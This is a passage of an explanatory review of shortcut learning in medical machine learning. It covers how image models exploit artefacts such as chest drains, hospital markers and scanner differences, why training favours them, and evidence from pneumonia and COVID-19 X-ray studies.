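# Shortcut learning in medical machine learning: how clinical models exploit artefacts of data collection, and which remedies work

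## What a shortcut is and how clinical data come to contain one

A pneumothorax is air trapped between a lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a neural network for detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays did far better on patients who already had a drain than on patients who had none. The network had probably learned to respond to the drain, which is usually there because somebody has already made the diagnosis.

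Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model predicts a diagnosis from something other than signs of the disease. It is a general hazard of medical machine learning, in which developers fit a model to the records of past patients, such as X-rays and their diagnoses, so that it can estimate the diagnoses of new patients. The records carry traces of the disease, but also of the hospital, the scanner, the treatment and how the patients were selected, and a model can predict from any of these.

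An *artefact* is a feature of the data that comes from data collection rather than the disease, such as a drain, a hospital's lettering in the corner of the film, or the noise of one make of scanner. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) separates visible objects in one spot, such as pen marks and text overlays, from the effects of the imaging device and its settings, which spread over the whole image and may be invisible to the human eye. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on an artefact or another attribute whose link to the diagnosis holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Age can be such an attribute if the patients with the disease in a dataset happen to be old and those without it young. The variable that the rule uses is the *shortcut attribute* (a), and the diagnosis is the *label* (y).

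The general concept comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one underlying problem. They list several older names for it, including the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his trainer, who unknowingly gave away the answer through body movements. Medical researchers still use the name. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

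### Groups, and how to score a model on them

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax. Most of those patients have a chest drain. A few patients without a pneumothorax also have a drain, since doctors use drains to remove fluid too.

| | Drain (a = 1) | No drain (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (y = 1) | 80, aligned | 20, misaligned |
| No pneumothorax (y = 0) | 10, misaligned | 890, aligned |

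Each cell is a *group* of all the cases that share one combination of label and shortcut attribute. The attribute points to the correct label in *aligned* cases and to the wrong one in *misaligned* cases. The simple rule "pneumothorax if there is a drain, otherwise none" gets 970 of the 1,000 cases right (97% accuracy) without any reference to the lung. It gets every case wrong in both misaligned groups, one of which consists of the 20 people with an untreated pneumothorax. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, is therefore zero.

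An *inverted test set*, which reverses the training correlation between attribute and label, exposes the same weakness in the overall score. Swapping the two columns of the table would create one, with no drain in 80 of the 100 pneumothoraces and a drain in 890 of the 900 other patients. The drain rule's accuracy would fall from 97% to 3%, while a model that reads the lung should lose little. Müller and Berens (2026) illustrate the problem this way in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, with a positive correlation in the training table and a negative one in the test table. No real hospital has data like this, but the design makes reliance on the attribute reduce accuracy enough to measure.

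Most models output a score between 0 and 1 and leave the cut-off to the user, so papers often report a measure other than accuracy, usually the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no rule, it is the average of the share of diseased cases the rule flags and the share of healthy cases it clears. The drain rule flags 80% of diseased cases and clears 99% of healthy ones, so its AUROC is about 0.89, which would look respectable in a paper. Among the patients without a drain, the AUROC is 0.5 because everyone gets the same score. On the inverted set it is about 0.11, well below chance.

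### The network and its training

A neural network for images has two parts that matter in what follows. The *encoder*, f, takes the image x, which is a grid of brightness values, and passes it through many layers of arithmetic until it has become a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. That list is the *representation*, z. The *last layer* multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results up and squeezes the sum into a probability p:

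z = f(x),  p = σ(w·z + b),  where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If one of the numbers in z rises whenever the image shows a drain, and its weight in w is large, the drain affects the model's diagnosis.

*Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, adjusts the encoder and the last layer together to make the average error on the n training cases as small as possible:

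minimize (1/n) · Σ ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ)

The error ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The attribute a appears nowhere in the formula. Nor does the formula distinguish the lung from the drain, and the 30 misaligned cases in the archive make up only 3% of the average. (Whether training then settles on the drain also depends on how easily the network can compute it, compared with the signs of the disease.)

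For a shortcut to arise, the attribute must correlate with the label, and the model must be able to read it off the input. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show with a short formula why readability matters:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The best prediction from an image is a mixture of the predictions for each value of the attribute, weighted by how probable each value is given the image. When the image reveals a, one weight is near 1, and the model can use a separate rule for each value. In the invented archive, 89% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 2% of those without. If an image is too blurred to show anything except the drain, a model that predicts an 89% chance of pneumothorax is correct for that archive. This is why Jones and Glocker argue that even a "perfect" model, with no error on its own data,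 would reproduce the dataset's bias.

How easily a classifier can recover a patient's attributes from a medical image varies a lot. When Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recover age, sex or race from chest X-rays, the AUROC was above 0.9 every time and reached 0.986 for sex in one dataset. For sex from retinal photographs, in a different dataset, it was 0.642. These results show how much information about an attribute an image contains, but they don't show that a diagnostic model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a correlation can exist in the data without the predictor using it, and that a scanner's identity can be recoverable from a representation without affecting the diagnosis. Demonstrating a shortcut requires evidence that the model relies on the cue, for instance that its prediction changes when the cue is changed.

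### From collection to correlation

Correlations between a disease and equipment such as a drain or a scanner arise unintentionally, most simply when datasets are pooled. Suppose that 30% of the patients in hospital A's data have pneumonia and 5% of those in hospital B's. Within either dataset, the hospital is the same for every patient, so it can't help predict pneumonia. If the two are combined in equal numbers, hospital A supplies six of every seven pneumonia cases, and any mark of its equipment becomes evidence of pneumonia. In the extreme case, all the diseased images come from one collection and all the healthy images from another. With no healthy images from the first collection or diseased images from the second, a model can't learn from the data to distinguish the disease from the source, and testing on the same data can't show that it has failed to. Adding more data of the same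 sort does not help. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues warn that merging datasets can itself create shortcuts.

The same thing happens inside a single hospital, because hospitals sort patients by how ill they are. Someone who cannot walk to the radiology department is X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, whose images look different and often carry a different marker. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, list these portable markers from intensive care, along with chest tubes, among the features that models use in place of the pathology. Sending the sickest patients to a particular ward or machine is good medicine, but it also adds signs of severity to the image that have nothing to do with the lungs.

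Treatment also leaves traces in the data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes how a treatment device becomes correlated with the disease because the people who have the disease get the device. A clinician's suspicion can leave a trace before any treatment starts. When a dermatologist draws a pen mark around a worrying mole or lays a ruler beside it, the photograph includes a sign of that suspicion. These traces appear only after somebody has noticed something, so they are missing from the patients whom a detector would help most.

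Investigators building research datasets often find their cases and controls in different ways. The patients may come from a specialist clinic and the healthy volunteers from an advertisement, so the two groups differ in age, medication and perhaps the machine used to examine them. Selection can even create a correlation where none existed. If curators discard blurred scans but keep those of confirmed cancers because cancers are scarce, every blurred scan in the dataset will show a cancer, even when blur and cancer are unrelated in the population.

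### The causal graph

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, gave the field a common language for these routes, the causal diagram. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change how likely B is, with everything else held constant. For pooling and for the sorting of patients the diagram looks like this:

```
     hospital or care process
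         /             \
        v               v
  disease (y)      artefact (a)
         \             /
          v           v
            image (x)
```

The arrow from the hospital to y represents how common the disease is among its patients; the hospital need not make anyone ill. The artefact and the disease are associated because they share a cause, the hospital, although no arrow joins them directly. Such a common cause is a *confounder*, and holding it fixed, by looking at one hospital at a time, removes the association. Castro and colleagues give an example from prostate cancer. A research team trains a model on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans, mostly of younger men, and then gives it to clinics with older patients and ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners. Image quality and age therefore change together between training and use, and the model may wrongly have learned that image quality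 predicts the risk of cancer.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, turn the graph into a condition that one can write down. Split the image into the part that the disease produces, x_z, and the part that the attribute produces, x_a. The dataset is free of bias if

p(y | x_z) = p(y | x_z, x_a)

that is, if the attribute's part of the image adds nothing once one knows the disease's part. Each of the routes above can break this equality.

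These shortcuts do not all arise from the same causal graph. In the chest drain example, the disease leads to treatment, which leads to the drain. There is no hospital to hold fixed, so restricting the data to one hospital would leave the correlation unchanged. In the blurred scans example, blur and cancer both affect whether a scan enters the dataset. Castro and colleagues call such a common effect a *collider*, and looking only at the included scans creates a correlation between its causes. All three graphs can produce the same two-by-two table, so developers cannot identify the graph from the table alone. Castro and colleagues advise them to find out how the data were gathered and annotated, and reconstruct the whole story behind them, before choosing a method.

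### What is not a shortcut

Overfitting, a more familiar failure, occurs when a model learns accidents of its particular training cases and does badly on new cases from the same source. The standard safeguard is to test the model on a random part of the data that was set aside, which detects overfitting but not shortcuts. A random fifth of the invented archive would contain about 16 pneumothoraces with a drain and 4 without, the same proportions as before, so the drain rule would again score about 97%.

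Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended feature, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as intended depends on the observer. In their taxonomy, an overfitted rule fails on held-out data from the same source, while a shortcut works on those data but fails on data that differ systematically. The usual way to get systematically different data is an *external test*, which uses data from an institution that supplied no training data. An external test can still miss a shortcut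 that works at both institutions. For example, doctors in most hospitals put drains into pneumothorax patients, so a model that relies on the drains to identify pneumothorax could pass.

It is harder to tell a shortcut from a legitimate predictor that is not the disease itself. Age, for example, is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease and shows in a brain scan. Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use it, and that forcing the model to ignore age would needlessly make its predictions worse. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether the link between a predictor and the disease would still hold where the model will be used. The link between age and Alzheimer's would still hold there, while a link that exists because one group had poor access to a clinic should not.

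A difference in prevalence between hospitals can be either useful information or a shortcut. If pneumonia really is six times as common at hospital A as at hospital B, a model used only at those two hospitals can properly adjust its estimates to match, much as a doctor who knows the ward does. The same adjustment becomes a shortcut when the model moves to a third hospital, or when A replaces its scanners. Jones and colleagues construct pairs of datasets, one with a link worth keeping and one with a link worth removing, that no analysis of the data alone could tell apart, so somebody who knows the clinic has to decide whether to keep the link. Even that may sometimes not be enough. In one of their examples, two regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of the illness, so the disease itself looks different in each, and they doubt that any known method could correct for this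 without collecting a better dataset.

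## Why training picks up the artefact

Ordinary training minimizes error on the training cases, and a model that uses the artefact has lower error on those cases than one that does not.

### The artefact in the optimal prediction

Take a set of patients whose images a model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a fraction q of them have the disease. The model gives them all the same probability p, so their average cross-entropy is

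−q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. The best answer is the true share of disease among the cases that look alike, so a model that can see a chest drain does best with separate answers for patients with and without one. Suppose that half the patients have a drain, that 75% of those with a drain and 25% of those without have a pneumothorax, and that the lungs are too blurred to read. A model that ignores the drain can do no better than 50% for everybody, with an average error of 0.69. Answering 75% and 25% instead brings the error down to 0.56. If the prevalences were 95% and 5%, using the drain would bring it down to 0.20.

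When the lung is readable, Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with the drain. The rule is easiest to use with odds, p / (1 − p), so that a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3. If a pneumothorax looks the same with and without a drain, then

odds of disease given the image and a = odds of disease given a × p(x_z | y = 1) / p(x_z | y = 0)

where x_z is again the part of the image that the disease produces. The first factor is the *prior odds*, which depend only on the drain. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often such a lung occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. With prevalences of 75% and 25%, the prior odds are 3 with a drain and 1/3 without, a ninefold difference.

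| | Lung 3 to 1 against disease | Lung 3 to 1 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Drain (prior odds 3) | odds 1, score 0.5 | odds 9, score 0.9 |
| No drain (prior odds 1/3) | odds 1/9, score 0.1 | odds 1, score 0.5 |

A drained patient with a healthy-looking lung and an undrained patient with a diseased-looking lung both score 0.5. If prevalence is instead 95% among drained patients and 5% among undrained patients, the prior odds are 19 and 1/19, which differ by a factor of 361. The drained patient then scores 0.86 and the undrained patient 0.14, and both scores are correct for the training data.

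A neural network can easily implement this rule. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, which the last layer already performs. The network needs only one number in its representation that is 1 with a drain and 0 without, and a weight of ln 9 (about 2.2) on it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data from the same source.

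Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe shortcut learning in these terms. A model is *calibrated* if, for instance, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a score of 0.7 have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately for patients with and without a drain, each group to its own prevalence. If the disease is then equally common in both, the scores are too high with a drain and too low without. (Recalibration, one of the remedies discussed later, corrects for the prior odds after training.)

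For one experiment, Kina and Petersen built a training set from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had a drain and 75% of the others had none. The odds of pneumothorax were therefore nine times higher for patients with a drain than for those without, whatever the overall share of disease. A standard image network, DenseNet-121, then reached an AUROC of 0.995 on cases where drain and disease were both present or both absent, and 0.226 on cases where only one was present.

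The optimal rule could also produce a score this far below chance, so the score alone does not show that the network ignores the lung. Under that rule, an undrained patient with a pneumothorax ranks above a drained patient without one only if the first patient's likelihood ratio, based on the lung evidence, is more than nine times the second's. Suppose that the logarithm of this ratio follows bell curves of equal width in diseased and healthy patients, and that the lung evidence alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The optimal rule would then score about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.23 on misaligned ones. An experiment can show that a network relies on an artefact more than its training data justify only if a better feature is available and the network leaves it unused.

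### Reliance beyond the optimum

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. One feature in their artificial data needed a single cut but predicted the label for only 95% of cases. The others placed the two classes in seven alternating bands, which takes six cuts, and each predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy, but with the simple feature added, they stopped at about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, so they had learned nothing usable from the bands. An extensive search over training settings did not help.

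The same preference for simple features appeared in images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digit. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their output, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. Shah and colleagues also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer and two perfectly predictive features, one simple and one in three bands. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the banded feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weights on the banded feature have hardly moved from their random starting values.

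It is less certain how far this *simplicity bias* extends beyond such constructions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. Their own definition and proofs cover networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also depend on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that a network applies between layers. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing this function shifted the network's reliance from one half of a digit-and-photograph collage to the other, but did not eliminate shortcut learning.

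One mechanism behind such a preference is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For the last layer and the cross-entropy, one case contributes

(p − y) · z

to the gradient. At the start, when p is about 0.5, every case pulls on the weights with a factor of 0.5. Suppose the network learns the drain first and soon gives drained pneumothorax patients a probability of 0.95. The factor for those patients shrinks to 0.05, and with it nine tenths of their contribution to learning anything else, including what a collapsed lung looks like. Misaligned cases still pull hard, but there are few of them.

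In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for a simplified, linearized network with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. Making the stronger feature stronger reduces what the trained network learns from the weaker one. They also tested spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores that keeps the network from becoming so confident based on one feature. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% in the worst group. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three points, so the training images contained enough information to recognize blond men.

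Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence of starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and even the optimal rule would have relied on it heavily. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images, while shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time because the designers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. In the test images, colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and the ordinary network's accuracy was 23.7%.

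The third influence is network size. Modern networks are often *overparameterized*, meaning larger than they need to be to fit every training case. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of increasing width on the same hair-color task, weighting the cases so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. The widest ones made no errors on the training images but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, even though their average error fell. On photographs of birds against water or land backgrounds, the worst-group error rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for the overparameterized ones.

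Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by memorization. A large network can fit any awkward case by using random details of that one image, but each memorized case adds to the weights, and training favors solutions with small weights. In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, a network that relies on the drain has 30 exceptions to memorize. If the lung is misleading on one film in ten, a network that relies on the lung has 100, and so needs larger weights. For a linear model, they proved that the squared size of the weights can stay within a bound proportional to the number of misaligned cases when the model uses the spurious feature, but must grow with the size of the whole training set when it uses only the real one. Their main theorem assumes an extreme imbalance, at least 2,000 aligned cases for each misaligned one. Under its conditions, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds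 of the worst group wrong, whereas a model too small to memorize can get less than a quarter wrong.

Network size therefore better explains why a remedy fails than why the shortcut arises. Sagawa and colleagues found that both small and large networks had poor worst-group accuracy when trained without the extra weight on small groups. In their simulations, the harm from size also disappeared when there were equal numbers of aligned and misaligned cases.

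Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on images of digits, celebrities and birds, and on artificial data, so applying it to medicine is an inference. The inference is plausible for chest drains, because a drain is a dense tube with sharp edges, whereas a small pneumothorax may show only as a faint line near the edge of the lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* uses simplicity bias to explain why networks learn treatment devices instead of disease features that are hard to detect. Medical datasets also tend to be small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that scarce data makes a single shortcut more likely to dominate, because so few patients lack it. The digit experiments cannot show how much of a given hospital model's reliance on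 drains comes from simplicity bias and how much from the prior odds.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Some attributes are easy for a network to recover even when no human can see them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally regard as impossible. On data from other institutions, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and using age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Predictions from one ninth of an X-ray were usually almost as good as those from the whole, and some information about race remained even at 4 by 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues found no property of the images that explained the result.

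Lotter (2024) later traced some of the race recognition in chest X-rays to acquisition parameters, the settings and choices staff make when taking an image. Race recognition would then depend partly on artefacts, although Gichoya and colleagues had still found it in models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but that race prediction was less accurate and did not carry over well to another institution. The paper attributes this to the networks inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

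Researchers often use a *probe* to test whether a disease model relies on an attribute such as race. They freeze the model's encoder and replace its last layer with a new one, trained to predict the attribute from the encoder's representation. Such probes can usually predict the attribute. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recovered age, race and sex from disease models for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs.

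A probe learns its own weights, so it can recover an attribute that has no effect on the disease model's score. Suppose that a representation has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, that the disease model scores patients by z₁ + z₂, and that the attribute determines z₁ − z₂. A probe can recover the attribute perfectly from this difference. But if the attribute changes and the disease does not, z₁ rises by as much as z₂ falls. The last layer adds the two numbers, so the changes cancel and the disease score stays the same.

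In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues make this argument with three scenarios. Two tasks can rely on separate features, on the same features with different weights, or on features and weights so similar that solving one task partly solves the other. A probe can succeed in the second and third scenarios, but the disease prediction carries information about the attribute only in the third. They studied disease models on more than 300,000 X-rays from two public collections and concluded that probing alone cannot establish whether a model uses a patient characteristic. When they resampled the test sets to correct for differences in population and disease prevalence, some of the differences in error rates between patient groups also disappeared. They recommend combining such resampling with inspecting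 the model directly and training it on disease and patient characteristics together.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) also cites an experiment on synthetic brain scans in which networks encoded biases that not all of them used for the main task. Failing to find a bias with a probe is more informative than finding one, because the network's last layer cannot easily use information that a probe cannot extract. Even then, a more powerful probe might have found the bias.

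### Why pretrained encoders do not remove the problem

Many developers no longer train an encoder themselves. They take a *foundation model*, an encoder that somebody else has trained on a very large collection of images, freeze it, and fit only a small classifier on top with their own data. Even if the encoder's training images lacked the local correlation between drains and pneumothorax, the classifier can learn it from the developers' data, as long as the encoder's representation contains information about whether a drain is present. The calculation with prior odds applies to the classifier just as it does to a whole network.

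General-purpose encoders preserve many details about a patient because their makers do not know in advance which ones users will need. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker and colleagues compared a foundation model with a model trained on CheXpert to detect disease. The foundation model's features differed more between men and women, and between racial groups, than the other model's did.

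Kina and Petersen trained ordinary classifiers on top of two frozen foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, using the same drain-biased training set. According to the developers' documentation, neither model had previously been trained on CheXpert. On aligned cases, where the drain points to the correct label, the AUROC was 0.88 for MedSigLIP and 0.90 for MedImageInsight. On misaligned cases, it fell to 0.58 and 0.64, a drop of more than 0.25 for each model. Both still did far better on these cases than the DenseNet, which scored 0.226 and whose encoder had also been trained on the biased data.

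Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They fitted classifiers to the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, using a public dataset with no added bias. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with a drain and 0.812 among those without. The small gap is little reassurance, because a classifier that has learned that pneumothorax is more common in patients with a drain can multiply the odds for all of them by the same factor, which leaves their ranking, and so the AUROC within that group, unchanged. The drain labels were also unreliable, as the automatic labelling had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

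## Failures caused by hospital, scanner and dataset assembly

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network would use the hospital as evidence of disease. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for an external test. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

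| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training the network on images from both hospitals hardly changed its performance at either one. It scored 0.733 on the NIH images, compared with 0.750 for the network trained only on NIH images, and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, compared with 0.802 for the network trained only on Mount Sinai images. On the pooled test images, however, it scored 0.931, far above its score at either hospital.

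### How sorting by hospital produces a high score

A pooled score can exceed both of its parts because the AUROC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who does not, and many of those pairs come from two different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases at the two hospitals (91.5%), but only 27,881 of the 138,648 other images (20.1%). The rule "pneumonia if the image comes from Mount Sinai" therefore has a true-positive rate of 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 0.201. For a yes-or-no rule,

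AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.857

This rule ignores the X-ray entirely, yet it scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test images, higher than either single-hospital network scored on patients from its own hospital.

The same counts go a long way towards explaining the 0.931. About 73% of all pairs match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with an NIH patient who has no pneumonia, and sorting by hospital gets every one of them right. In another 25% both patients come from the same hospital, so the network has to rely on something else, and there it succeeds 80.5% or 73.3% of the time. In the remaining 2% the pneumonia patient is from the NIH and the other from Mount Sinai. A network that ranked everybody at Mount Sinai above everybody at the NIH, and read the lungs only to order patients within each hospital, would score

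0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 ≈ 0.93

This doesn't prove that the network worked that way, since evidence from the lungs also helps with pairs from different hospitals. But the rule that minimizes training error would work nearly that way. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, so only very strong evidence from the lungs could outweigh the hospital.

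### Varying the prevalence

Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in many ways besides pneumonia prevalence, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the prevalence at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5% while varying how many of the cases came from each hospital. Men and women had pneumonia equally often in every set. The second column below shows the result of applying the formula above to each set, and the other two show the network's AUROC.

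| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference in prevalence between the two grew, whichever had more pneumonia, the network scored better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because only the correlation between hospital and label changed between experiments.

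The shortcut may also have made the network worse at a new hospital, but this is less certain. Although the Indiana scores fall as the imbalance grows, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced one). In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, 0.815, perhaps because it had seen more varied images. The fall from 0.931 on pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mainly due to the pooled score being inflated, which a developer who tested only on pooled data would not have noticed.

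Not every drop in performance between hospitals comes from a shortcut. The network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. The network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH images, so most of the drop probably comes from the NIH images being harder to classify, or their labels less reliable. The gap between the two networks was larger on Mount Sinai images, where the NIH network scored 0.695 against 0.802.

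### What revealed the hospital

A separate network trained to identify the source of an X-ray did so correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The most obvious clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which differed between hospitals. Cropping out the token would probably not have prevented the network from identifying the source. Zech and colleagues divided the network's final map of the image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, although the regions aren't fully independent because each takes in some of its surroundings. The researchers suspect that the network detected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

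The same problem appeared inside Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, and a network could tell whether these images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department). Only by looking through the images did the researchers learn why the task was so easy. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white instead of black. The images also carried distinctive text. Zech and colleagues did not show that their pneumonia network used this cue, but it was available, and restricting the data to one hospital would not have removed it.

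Part of the difference in prevalence came from the labels. A program at Mount Sinai read the radiologists' reports and marked an image as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources applied. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The higher rate of pneumonia that a network learned to expect at Mount Sinai therefore reflected both more actual pneumonia and looser labelling.

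### COVID-19 datasets with one source for each diagnosis

In the study by Zech and colleagues, each hospital contributed patients with and without pneumonia. Pooling was more extreme in many of the datasets used to build COVID-19 detectors in 2020. All the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so the source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 1.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays to find out what it had learned. They had to do this because researchers generally published instructions rather than trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their results therefore apply to a typical way of building these detectors, which they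 varied in many ways, and not to any one published model.

DeGrave and colleagues built their first COVID-19 dataset in the usual way, taking positive and negative images from different sources. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. A DenseNet-121 trained on these data did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain.

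The researchers considered several other explanations for the loss. A large network might memorize irrelevant detail, but the gap between internal and external performance did not shrink when they used an older, simpler network or a logistic regression on the features of a frozen encoder. The task itself might also have changed, because images published in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish patients had counted as positive because of a laboratory test, whatever their lungs looked like. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on them.

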